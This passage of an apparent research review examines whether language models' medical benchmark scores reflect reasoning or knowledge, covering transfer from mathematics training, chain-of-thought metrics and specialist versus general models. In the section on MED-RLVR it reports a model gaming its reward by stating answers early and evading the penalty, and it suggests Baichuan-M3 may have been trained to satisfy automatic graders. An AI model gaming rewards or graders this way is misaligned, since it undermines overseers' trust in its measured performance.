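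Something other than reasoning might still explain the gap on BioASQ-QA, which mixes yes-or-no questions with questions that ask for a name, a list or a short summary. A model can guess a yes-or-no answer but can easily leave items out of a list. If the classifier put more of the lists and summaries in the reasoning-heavy group, the form of the answer could produce much of the gap. Comparing the two groups within a single form of answer would help test this. Until someone does, BioASQ-QA is the strongest reason not to dismiss the gap entirely.

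### Hard questions and reasoning questions

Adjusting for the mix of questions at all may also be a mistake. MedXpertQA may be hard because its questions require reasoning, and reasoning may matter most in the hardest cases. If so, comparing questions only within each benchmark would remove part of the effect the study set out to measure.

The way Zuo and colleagues built MedXpertQA gives this argument some support. They collected 26,675 text questions and kept fewer than a tenth of them. They used examinees' past answers to remove questions that people found easy. They also tested eight language models on the questions and dropped any that one of the weaker models answered correctly in all four attempts. Finally, they used language models to write more wrong answers, bringing the number of options to ten.

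This selection is the simplest explanation for the low scores on both kinds of question. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.5% on the knowledge-heavy questions in MedXpertQA, less than half its score on those in MedMCQA, so MedXpertQA is hard even on questions that mainly require factual knowledge.

But questions were kept in MedXpertQA based on whether models failed them, so its knowledge questions are mostly about facts that models do not reliably know. This makes the knowledge and reasoning questions look more alike than they might otherwise have. If reasoning questions were kept more often because models found them harder, their large share of MedXpertQA is itself a sign that models are weaker at reasoning, and adjusting for the mix would remove part of a real gap. Labelling the discarded questions as well would show whether reasoning questions were kept more often.

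MedXpertQA came with its own "reasoning" and "understanding" labels, so the two kinds of question can be compared without the classifier. The scores below are for the text questions. The GPT-5 family's scores come from *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from Zuo and colleagues.

| Who answered | Reasoning | Understanding |
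|---|---|---|
| Medical students and trainees | 41.7% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 19.9% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 23.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 30.6% | 29.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| o1 (December 2024), on a tenth of the questions | 46.2% | 39.7% |
| GPT-5 nano (August 2025) | 36.4% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5 mini (August 2025) | 45.9% | 43.8% |
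| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 57.0% | 54.8% |

Most models without special reasoning training, though not GPT-4o, did worse on the reasoning questions than on the understanding questions. The reasoning models did about equally well on both or slightly better on reasoning. The lead of o1 on reasoning could be due to chance, because it is based on only about 58 understanding questions. The trainees scored 3.7 points lower on reasoning, which suggests that those questions are somewhat harder for people too. A model that scores the same on both is therefore doing better on reasoning, relative to understanding, than the trainees did.

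The labels also affect the gap for DeepSeek-R1. It scores half a point higher on reasoning than on knowledge with the original labels, but 1.6 points lower with the classifier's labels in a separate run by Thapa and colleagues.

It is easy to mistake progress on hard questions for progress in reasoning. GPT-5 gained about 26 points over GPT-4o on MedXpertQA but only 4.8 on MedQA, and Florea and colleagues attribute the larger gain mainly to better reasoning. But the gain was 26.3 points on the reasoning questions and 25.3 on the understanding questions, so it hardly depended on the type. GPT-4o had already reached 91.0% on MedQA, which left little room for improvement there. (The GPT-4o scores that they list for MedXpertQA match the earlier ones to two decimal places, so they may have taken them from the original paper.)

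A second evaluation found a bigger difference between the two types. *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (Hou, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 gained 34 points over GPT-4o on reasoning questions and 26 on understanding questions. About three-quarters of the questions are labelled as reasoning, so the overall gain should be about 32 points, but the reported gain is 28.8, from 26.0% to 54.8%. The breakdown may come from a run with a different prompt.

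The order changes again on MedXpertQA's separate set of questions with images, where GPT-5 scored 70.0% on reasoning and 74.4% on understanding. GPT-5's small lead on reasoning in the text questions evidently does not extend to these. The scores are not comparable with those for the text questions, because the image questions have only five options.

Newer models score higher on the image questions, but some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the public test. Mercor, a company that produces evaluation data for AI developers, tested models on the original image questions and on 200 private questions of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 79.5% on the original questions and 64.7% on the private ones, and Claude Opus 5 scored 79.8% and 64.1%. The scores may be lower on the private questions because those questions are harder, or because the models saw some of the public ones in training.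 Mercor's leaderboard does not give separate scores for reasoning and understanding, so it cannot show whether these models still have a gap between the two.

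## Whether reasoning learned from mathematics carries over to medicine

Showing that non-medical training improves a model's performance in medicine requires comparing the same model with and without that extra training. The gains of newer models over older ones are not enough to show this. Two studies from 2025 attempted something like this comparison with models of 7 billion parameters. A team at Microsoft Research concluded that reasoning learned from general text and mathematics helps with medicine, while a team from UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University concluded that it mostly does not.

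### A gain from general training

In *X-REASONER* (2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that accepts text and images. They first fine-tuned it on 114,000 questions in mathematics, coding and science, with chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning on 57,000 mathematics questions. Neither stage used a medical dataset, though some of the science questions may have touched on biology.

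The team also tested each stage separately and trained other copies on medical questions from MedQA. MMLU-Pro-Health is the health section of a harder version of MMLU.

| Training | MedQA | MMLU-Pro-Health |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 47.8% |
| Fine-tuning on general questions | 55.2% | 50.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | – | 50.7% |
| Both general stages | – | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuning on MedQA | 61.9% | 54.2% |
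| Reinforcement learning on MedQA | – | 53.6% |

(A second table in the paper puts the score after reinforcement learning on mathematics at 50.3%.)

General training improved medical question answering, but less than medical training did. General fine-tuning raised MedQA scores by 4.7 points, compared with 11.4 for medical fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised MMLU-Pro-Health scores by 2.9 points, compared with 5.8 for the same method on medical questions. The two general stages together came close to the medical results, but they used about 171,000 questions, while MedQA has about 10,000 for training.

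The MedQA gain is about 60 more correct answers out of 1,273, too many to attribute to chance. The 2.9-point gain from mathematics on MMLU-Pro-Health is less certain. If the test contains the same 818 questions that members of the team used in another paper, the gain is only about 24 questions, which could be due to chance.

Some of the improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on the general questions and their answers, without chains of thought, and its MedQA score still rose from 49.3% to 52.1%. Practice at answering questions in the expected form might explain part of that gain.

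Fine-tuning on long chains of thought also caused the model to give no final answer in about 17% of its responses. It kept rechecking and repeating itself until it ran out of space. The fix was to limit the length of the thinking stage. When the output reached the limit, the software inserted the marker that normally ends this stage, which forced the model to answer. This nearly eliminated the problem and raised the MedQA score of the copy trained on medical chains of thought from 56.0% to 61.9%.

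That is a bigger improvement than the 4.7 points from general fine-tuning. A study that counts unfinished answers as wrong could therefore conclude that reasoning doesn't transfer, when the model only failed to stop generating text.

### A loss after distillation

Wu and colleagues (2025), in *KNOWLEDGE or REASONING?*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of the two small distilled models whose gap remained after adjusting for the mix of questions. They trained both on about 40,000 medical problems, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The distilled model's average accuracy on five medical tests was much lower than Qwen2.5-7B's, although it should have had an advantage if general reasoning carries over to medicine.

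| Starting model | After medical fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.79% | 60.02% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.07% | 31.48% |

The distilled model did worse on all five tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that its earlier training on mathematics and code conflicted with the medical knowledge they were trying to add.

The second column is a reason for caution. Reinforcement learning on medical problems should not normally make a model much worse at medicine, yet the distilled model's score on PubMedQA fell from 66.1% to 50.7%. Something may have gone wrong in the training. The paper's text also gives the average as 54.06%, while the table gives 60.02%, which matches the five scores listed there.

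### Measuring the steps of an answer

To find out why the distilled model did worse, Wu and colleagues devised two measures for its chains of thought, one meant to capture reasoning and the other knowledge.

For both, GPT-4o first divides a chain of thought into t steps. An untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B then reads the question and the first i steps, and assigns a probability P_i to the correct answer. If that answer is N tokens long, its perplexity is:

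PPL_i = P_i^(−1/N)

Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of the correct answer, and rises as the answer becomes less likely. Information Gain is the average fall in perplexity per step:

Information Gain = (1/t) × sum over all steps of (PPL_(i−1) − PPL_i)

For the second measure, GPT-4o extracts the medical claim in each step, a search finds related passages in medical textbooks, and GPT-4o judges whether the claim agrees with them. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that pass:

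Knowledge Index = (steps that agree with the textbooks) / t

One MedQA question describes a woman who is 22 weeks pregnant and has burning when she urinates, but no fever or tenderness over the kidneys. The correct treatment is nitrofurantoin. The answer below and its probabilities are invented, and the drug's name counts as a single token.

| Step | True? | P | Perplexity | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
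| Question alone | – | 0.20 | 5.00 | – |
| 1. The symptoms suggest a bladder infection. | Yes | 0.25 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 2. Ciprofloxacin and doxycycline are best avoided in pregnancy. | Yes | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3. Ampicillin is unsuitable because it causes birth defects. | No | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The Information Gain is (1.00 + 2.00 + 0.75) / 3 = 1.25, and the Knowledge Index is 2/3, or 67%. Step 3 is false, since the usual objection to ampicillin is that many of the bacteria resist it. But the step still makes the correct answer more likely by removing a competing answer. Wu and colleagues wanted to detect cases like this, which a score for the final answer alone would miss.

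The formula for Information Gain has a weakness, however. When the falls are added up, all the intermediate perplexities cancel out:

Information Gain = (PPL_0 − PPL_t) / t

Information Gain depends only on the starting and final perplexity and the number of steps. Suppose the answer had a fourth step, "Cranberry extract does not cure a bladder infection", which is true but leaves the probability at 0.80. Information Gain would drop from 1.25 to 0.94, and the Knowledge Index would rise from 67% to 75%.

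Wu and colleagues report the same pattern after medical fine-tuning. The Knowledge Index rose, and Information Gain fell by an average of 38.9% across medicine and mathematics. They describe the fall as a loss of reasoning quality caused partly by redundant steps. Padding an answer with true but unnecessary statements would produce this pattern even if the model's inferences were as good as before.

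The average Information Gain over the five tests is also hard to interpret because about four-fifths of it comes from MedMCQA. Information Gain is around 9 on that test but below 0.2 on MedQA. The reported values are hard to reconcile too. After medical fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B averages 2.35 in the main table but 0.22 in the later discussion.

The paper reports a correlation of 0.998 between the Knowledge Index and accuracy, about 0.3 higher than the correlation between Information Gain and accuracy. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that medical questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. The 0.998 can be reproduced from the averages of only four trained models, two from each starting point, using the 54.06% given in the text. With the 60.02% given in the table, the correlation is 0.987.

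Four models are too few to show that knowledge matters more. The same four averages give a correlation of 0.70 for Information Gain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.80 to 0.99. The models also fall into two pairs, each with its own starting model, so the correlations largely reflect the difference between the two starting models, which could have many causes.

The Knowledge Index also depends heavily on GPT-4o, which divides the answer, extracts the claims and judges them. GPT-4o was unreliable when Thapa and colleagues had it sort questions by whether they test knowledge or reasoning. Comparing a claim with a textbook passage is probably easier, but a true claim could still look false if the passage is poorly chosen.

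### The two models had different origins

Wu and colleagues describe the distilled model as a variant of Qwen2.5-7B and argue that the shared starting point makes the comparison fair. But DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists the starting point as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics. DeepSeek then fine-tuned it on about 805,000 examples, three-quarters of them mathematics or code.

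The distilled model therefore differed from plain Qwen2.5-7B before its medical training began, both because it started from a mathematical base model and because it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Either difference could have reduced its medical knowledge, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. It shows only that this model was a poor starting point for medical training, which does not establish that reasoning generally fails to transfer.

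The mathematical base is probably not the whole explanation. DeepSeek built its 8-billion-parameter Llama version from a general model, yet its mix-adjusted gap was nearly the same as the Qwen version's. The length of the training examples may also have mattered. Wu and colleagues limited theirs to 1,024 tokens, while DeepSeek's averaged more than 5,000, so the medical training may have disrupted a tendency to reason at length.

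DeepSeek built its 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on ordinary versions of Qwen2.5, so they allow a comparison without the mathematical base. *MEDCALC-R1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested them on MedCalc-Bench, where a model reads a patient's notes and calculates a value such as a drug dose or risk score.

| Size | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10.8% | 23.4% |
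| 14 billion | 19.9% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 24.9% | 39.0% |

The distilled models lose at every size, but this may not support Wu and colleagues, because the token limit probably cut off many answers before the model had finished. Wang and colleagues limited the open models to 2,048 tokens, while the mathematical examples that DeepSeek used for distillation averaged about 6,100. Cut-off answers would also explain why models trained so heavily on mathematics did badly at clinical arithmetic. The full DeepSeek-R1, which Wang and colleagues ran through DeepSeek's own service, scored 74.0%.

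### Imitation and reinforcement learning

The training method may explain more of the conflict than the subject matter does. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of mathematics problems. They trained one with reinforcement learning and the other two to imitate a larger model's solutions, one with long thinking and the other without. The tests included HeadQA, which contains questions from Spanish healthcare examinations.

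| Training on mathematics | Average on mathematics tests | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 37.6% |
| Imitation, with long thinking | 49.8% | 34.8% |
| Imitation, without long thinking | 32.3% | 35.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 40.2% |

All three copies improved at mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning improved on the medical test. Its gain there was small, at 2.6 points compared with 26.1 in mathematics. The base model's low HeadQA score suggests that it had trouble with the question format, so some of the gain could come from learning to give a proper final answer.

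Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. Imitation trains the model to reproduce another model's text word by word, which can overwrite unrelated abilities. Reinforcement learning changes the model less because it uses answers the model already produces. On four tests of conversation, common sense, instruction-following and factual accuracy, the average score fell from 45.7% to 21.1% after imitation with long thinking but rose to 53.2% after reinforcement learning.

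This fits the poor result for DeepSeek's distilled model, which had learned by imitation. But imitation doesn't always damage medical performance, since Liu and colleagues also used it and saw MedQA scores rise. Their training examples covered science and code as well as mathematics, and they started from a model that already followed instructions well. They also dealt with the answers that never ended.

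Reinforcement learning can also work on medical questions directly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MED-RLVR*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MedQA using only the correct option letters as supervision. It did about as well on MedQA as a fine-tuned copy and about 8 points better on MMLU-Pro-Health. However, the fine-tuned copy had learned to answer without a chain of thought, so the 8 points could come from the reinforcement learning, the written reasoning or both.

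The model also learned shortcuts. For a time it began its "thinking" by stating the answer and then justified it. Zhang and colleagues tried to penalise this, but the model found other ways to reveal the answer early. They saw none of the self-checking that others had observed in mathematics. With six options, a random guess earns the reward one time in six, so a model can collect rewards without reasoning well. A guess at a mathematics problem almost never succeeds, which may make mathematics better for learning careful reasoning.

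The results from *X-REASONER* complicate that argument. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lengthened the model's answers on MMLU-Pro-Health from 105 words to 166. The same training on medical questions shortened them to 87 words, and the shorter answers were more accurate.

### When more reasoning does not help

Experiments on medical images test more directly whether written reasoning is useful. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on a 2-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about such images. One version had to write out its reasoning, while another earned a reward only if it gave the answer alone. They trained each version on one of eight kinds of image at a time, such as X-rays or MRI scans, and tested it on all eight.

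The version without written reasoning was more accurate overall, at 72.5% against 69.9% for the version with it. Splitting the published results by image type shows that it led on both the kind it had trained on (98.4% against 96.7%) and the other seven kinds (68.8% against 66.1%).

A second experiment divided the questions by task, such as identifying a body part or diagnosing a disease. The version without reasoning again did better on the task it had trained on, but both versions scored 69.5% on unfamiliar tasks.

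Lai and colleagues suspect that the model relied on general reasoning patterns that worked poorly on medical images because it was trained without expert examples of medical reasoning. That is plausible for such a small model. Many of the questions also ask what kind of image or tissue is shown, and reasoning in words may not help to recognise it. The result is therefore weak evidence about questions based on long patient histories.

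Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *m1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on medical questions with chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, then tested them on text questions with different limits on how many tokens they could use for thinking. Accuracy rose with the limit but levelled off at around 4,000 tokens. They also replaced the marker that ends thinking with the word "Wait", which makes the model continue. This often leads a model to find its own mistakes in mathematics, but in medicine it helped very little and sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

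One question was about a girl whose kidneys had fused at the lower end. The model first correctly answered that the inferior mesenteric artery blocks such kidneys as they rise through the abdomen before birth. When made to reason further, it made a false statement about the anatomy and changed its answer. In another case, the smallest model with the least training wrote the longest chain of thought but lacked the knowledge that the anterior ethmoidal artery, which supplies part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The two larger or better-trained models had this knowledge and answered correctly in fewer words.

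Huang and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge limits what longer thinking can achieve in medicine. The examples support this, but the models may have stopped benefiting at 4,000 tokens simply because they had never learned to use more. Most of their training examples were about 1,000 tokens long, and few exceeded 3,000.

### Missing knowledge as an explanation

A mathematics problem usually contains all the information specific to it, and the general rules needed to solve it are few enough for a model to have learned them well. A medical question often depends on a fact that is not in the question and cannot be deduced, such as which artery supplies the nose. Training on mathematics might teach a model to compare options and check its conclusions, but it won't teach the model these medical facts.

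Reinforcement learning cannot easily fill such gaps, because a model learns nothing from a question it gets wrong on every attempt. *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) supports this with experiments on medical images, in which the gain from reinforcement learning depended on how often the starting model got at least one of 16 attempts right. Training on one kind of image did little to improve performance on very different kinds.

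*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) separated the contributions of reasoning and knowledge more directly. It fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions and found that adding chains of thought to the examples improved accuracy by 2.7 points. Basing those chains on medical articles from Wikipedia added another 3.3 points.

Missing knowledge may also explain why transfer differs between checking reasoning and producing it. Process reward models judge each step of a solution. According to *MedPRMBench* (2026), those trained on mathematics miss most clinical errors, while one trained on medical reasoning ranked fourth of ten on two mathematical tests. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for question answering. Reinforcement learning on mathematics helped with medicine, but reinforcement learning on MedQA lowered the score on GSM8K,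 a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.0% to 85.7%. A model that doesn't know the relevant fact can't spot an error about it, but can sometimes still rule out the wrong options in a multiple-choice question.

Some evidence from outside medicine supports the idea that mathematics is unusually good training. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which covered four subjects but not medicine, only training on mathematics improved results on all the others.

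### Evidence from larger models

A 7-billion-parameter model can store far fewer medical facts than the models people now use, so missing knowledge could be mainly a problem of small models. Published work on larger models addresses this only indirectly.

DeepSeek's full-size models offer the most informative comparison. According to Guo, Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share the same 671-billion-parameter base, but R1 had much more reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. When Zuo and colleagues tested both on MedXpertQA, R1 led V3 by 14.0 points on the reasoning questions and 12.4 on the understanding questions. These gains are much larger than those in the small-model experiments. R1's training also included general material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mathematics, but it is good evidence that reasoning training can help a large model with medicine.

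The gain on the understanding questions is surprising if reasoning training helps only with inference. Writing out related facts may help a model recall the one it needs. R1 also beat V3 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, by 30.1% to 24.9%. A model may have learned a fact but be unable to produce it reliably at the first attempt. Thinking for longer can help with that, but not with a fact the model never learned. Small models have probably learned fewer facts, which would explain why they gain less.

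Warner and colleagues found that in other model families, too, the thinking versions usually score higher than the ordinary versions on medical tests, though the Ministral family was an exception.

General reasoning training also does not seem to prevent a larger model from learning medicine afterwards. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), medical training improved the scores of Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model, on all six medical tests. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model that did so badly in Wu and colleagues' study may therefore be a special case.

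Knowledge may also stop being the main obstacle as models grow. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) evaluates 32 leading models that had to request test results before diagnosing and treating blood cancers. The researchers attribute most failures to models not asking for the information they needed rather than to a lack of medical knowledge. Examination questions cannot reveal this weakness because they supply all the findings at the start.

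## Medical fine-tuning compared with general models

Medical training can improve a general model even if no specialist model beats the best general model on the market. People who discuss specialist models often confuse these two comparisons. A developer who already has a general model can test it before and after medical training to see whether it improves, but a hospital choosing a product needs to know how specialist models compare with the best general one.

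### Early comparisons

In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested GPT-4, which had no medical fine-tuning, with a prompting method called Medprompt. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method finds solved questions similar to the new one and puts them in the prompt. It then asks the question several times with the options in different orders and combines the answers. GPT-4 reached 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, Google's specialist model. Med-PaLM 2 started from a different general model, so the gap does not show that Google's medical training failed. GPT-4 also had medical help from the solved questions in its prompts.

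Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem Not to Be Superior to Generalist Models*, compared medically fine-tuned models with the general models they were built from. The researchers wanted questions that the fine-tuned models had probably not trained on, so they used 140 recent case challenges from the journal JAMA and 347 from NEJM, along with newer tests on hospital documents. The table shows some of the results on the journal cases.

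| Specialist and its general counterpart | JAMA: specialist, general | NEJM: specialist, general |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B, Llama-3-70B (2024) | 66.4%, 65.0% | 74.1%, 74.6% |
| Med42-70B, Llama-2-70B (2023) | 52.9%, 45.7% | 56.5%, 43.5% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B, Llama-3-8B (2024) | 17.9%, 57.1% | 30.0%, 64.3% |
| BioMistral-7B, Mistral-7B | 27.9%, 52.1% | 37.2%, 46.4% |

The two small medical models did much worse than their general counterparts, while OpenBioLLM-70B roughly tied with its counterpart. Med42 was clearly better than Llama 2, at least on the NEJM cases. Even OpenBioLLM-70B fell behind on hospital documents. It scored 62.9%, compared with 91.7% for Llama-3-70B, on a test of whether a model notices that a patient's record does not contain the answer.

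Dorfner and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow subject overwrites abilities the model already had. That would fit the smaller losses in large models, whose weights may change less. But some of the scores are too low for missing knowledge to explain. The medical model PMC-Llama-7B got 2.3% of the multiple-choice NEJM questions right, far below chance, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Such failures matter to users, but they make the score a poor measure of how much medicine the model knows.

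### Specialists built from general models' reasoning

The next generation of open specialists learned from chains of thought that stronger general models had written. Thapa and colleagues describe how their developers made the training sets:

- For HuatuoGPT-o1, GPT-4o solved about 20,000 problems from MedQA and MedMCQA. A verifier checked each attempt, and GPT-4o revised its reasoning until it reached the correct answer. The developers then added reinforcement learning.
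- For MedReason, GPT-4o wrote 32,682 chains of thought guided by a knowledge graph, a database of links between medical concepts such as diseases and symptoms.
- For m1, the developers selected about 23,000 difficult and varied questions, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning. This set is m23k. Its chains average 955 words, compared with 312 for HuatuoGPT-o1's set (medical-o1) and 371 for MedReason.

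Thapa and colleagues removed the test questions they could find from these sets and retrained Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) on each one. They also trained the model on the same questions and final answers without the reasoning. In a third setup, they left the weights unchanged and added the two most similar training examples to each prompt. The figures are overall accuracy on their 11 benchmarks.

| Use of the data | medical-o1 | MedReason | m23k |
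|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 50.7% | 51.6% | 47.8% |
| Fine-tuning on answers and reasoning | 51.9% | 50.4% | 56.1% |

The size of the gain from medical data depends on the baseline. The original Llama model scored 44.4% when it had to answer immediately and 51.6% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Every entry in the table is above the first score, but compared with the second, fine-tuning on medical-o1 added almost nothing and fine-tuning on MedReason made the model slightly worse. Only m23k with its reasoning gave a clear improvement, of 4.5 points. With Qwen2.5-7B as the starting model, m23k improved on step-by-step prompting by 2.7 points.

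Thapa and colleagues attribute m23k's advantage to the quality and length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and their supplementary results support this. Another copy of Llama, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to problems from the HuatuoGPT-o1 project, scored 74.2% on MedQA, while the copy trained on GPT-4o's solutions scored 64.0%. The choice of teacher model therefore seems to matter a lot, although longer reasoning chains may account for part of the difference.

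### Training on hard reasoning questions

Thapa and colleagues then built a specialist medical model, BioMed-R1, and tested which kind of extra training question would help it. They collected 7,627 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and HeadQA that their classifier labelled reasoning-heavy and that neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly more than half the time. For comparison, they made a set of the same size from equally hard knowledge questions and another from hard questions of either kind. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for all three sets. Each row in the table shows the effect of adding one kind of training to a model already fine-tuned on m23k, except the last row, where the model had no fine-tuning on reasoning.

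| Extra training | Llama: knowledge, reasoning | Qwen: knowledge, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5%, 47.1% | 55.9%, 41.3% |
| Fine-tuning, hard mixed questions | 60.0%, 47.9% | 57.2%, 42.9% |
| Fine-tuning, hard knowledge questions | 60.1%, 47.1% | 57.6%, 41.3% |
| Fine-tuning, hard reasoning questions | 60.5%, 49.1% | 58.0%, 44.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, hard reasoning questions | 63.6%, 49.0% | 58.7%, 44.8% |
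| Reinforcement learning only, m23k and hard reasoning questions | 59.5%, 43.6% | 54.4%, 37.2% |

Fine-tuning on hard reasoning questions raised Llama's reasoning accuracy by two percentage points, or about 83 more correct answers out of 4,138. Fine-tuning on equally hard knowledge questions did not change it. Chance could produce a difference nearly as large as Llama's gain, but Qwen's results follow the same pattern with a larger gain of 3.4 points, so the effect is probably real.

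It is less certain what the models learned, because the same classifier, which is sensitive to length and format, chose the training questions and sorted the test questions. A model trained on long patient stories may get better at handling them without reasoning any better. The gain was also uneven across benchmarks. By the benchmark-level figures, about 23 of Llama's 83 extra correct answers came from MedMCQA, which contains only 357 of the reasoning-heavy test questions, while about three came from MedQA, which contains 833. Reinforcement learning on the reasoning questions also raised Llama's knowledge score more than its reasoning score, by 3.1 points against 1.9, so the label on a training question evidently does not determine which kind of test question will benefit.

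Thapa and colleagues trained the final BioMed-R1 models on m23k, the hard reasoning questions and, for robustness, some examples that begin with a wrong answer. The 32-billion-parameter version, built on Qwen2.5-32B, nearly matches HuatuoGPT-o1-70B in overall accuracy at less than half the size.

### Medmarks

*Medmarks* compares many more models, 61 in total. Warner and colleagues tested all of them on the 19 benchmarks, out of 30, whose answers a program can check. They tested 12 of the stronger models on the open-ended benchmarks, where language models grade the answers.

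They rank the models by a weighted mean win rate. A model's win rate on a benchmark is the share of its comparisons with other models that it wins, and the weighted mean combines these rates across benchmarks. For example, a model that won three-quarters of its comparisons on one test and half on another would have a mean of 0.625 if both tests counted equally. A single ranking can therefore include tests of very different difficulty. But a win rate depends on which other models are compared, and it does not show how many more questions a model answered correctly. For the same reason, win rates on the checkable tests are not comparable with those on the open-ended tests.

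On the checkable tests, the average win rate was 0.373 for the smallest models, 0.455 for small ones, 0.502 for medium ones, 0.546 for large open ones and 0.645 for commercial ones. A difference of 0.04 or 0.05 is therefore about the gap between small and medium open models, or between medium and large ones. The table compares five medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from.

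| Specialist | Win rate | General model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B (2025) | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 |
| MedGemma 27B (2025) | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 |
| AntAngelMed 100B | 0.552 | Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (2025) | 0.552 | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B (2026) | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 |

Warner and colleagues conclude that medically fine-tuned models outperform the matching general models. The two MedGemma comparisons are good evidence for this, although Google's general Gemma models were weak for their size and medical training only brought them up to about average. The other comparisons are less convincing. A second table in the paper lists AntAngelMed at 0.489 and Ling Flash at 0.487, which would make the gain negligible. Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning and the Qwen2.5 model it is compared with does not, so Baichuan-M2's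 lead could come from reasoning training rather than medical training. Qwen3 30B Thinking, a newer general model, slightly outperformed Baichuan-M2.

Baichuan-M3 is the most informative case because its starting model was already strong at reasoning. It did no better than that model on the checkable tests, but it scored higher on the open-ended ones, 0.568 to 0.516. It ranked third of 12 on the open-ended tests, behind GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 but ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Medical training may have improved the advice it writes without adding much factual knowledge.

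The training may also have taught the model to satisfy automatic markers. According to Ren and colleagues, the developers of earlier Baichuan medical models based rewards partly on another model's judgement. If they did the same for M3, the training would have resembled the test. Automatic scores can also vary with the marking model. When Ren and colleagues had two models mark the same 500 HealthBench answers, GPT-4.1 gave a score of 24.7% and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave 42.0%.

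Warner and three other authors work at Sophont, a start-up that develops AI models for medicine, so the company stands to gain if people believe medical training is worthwhile. Three more work at Prime Intellect, which supplied computing credits and whose software the team used. But the code is public, and the paper reports the unfavourable result for Baichuan-M3 as well as the favourable ones.

Training a model to reason often made as much difference as medical training. Qwen3 14B Thinking, a general model about half the size of MedGemma 27B, had a win rate of 0.544, well above MedGemma's. However, the Ministral family's thinking versions did worse, and Warner and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was forgetting, too little training or something else.

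*Medmarks* also tested how reasoning effort affects OpenAI's open gpt-oss models (August 2025), which have low, medium and high settings. More effort helped on almost every test, with PubMedQA among the few exceptions. Moving the 120-billion-parameter model from medium to high raised its win rate from 0.577 to 0.587. Huang and colleagues' m1, however, stopped benefiting from longer reasoning at around 4,000 tokens, possibly because its training examples were short. Models in *Medmarks* wrote longer answers to questions they got wrong, probably because they spend more effort on hard questions.

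### Examinations and hospital records

Ren and colleagues tested medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and their general counterparts, on eight existing question sets. They then built a new test, MR-Bench, from 1,000 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. In half of the test, the model receives a patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the prescription list, and must choose the missing drugs from eight options. Where possible, the wrong options include drugs that would interact badly with the right one. In the other half, the model chooses which procedures the patient should have.

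| Model | Starting model | Eight existing tests | MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | – | 44.0% | 37.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 54.6% | 40.4% |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 39.1% |
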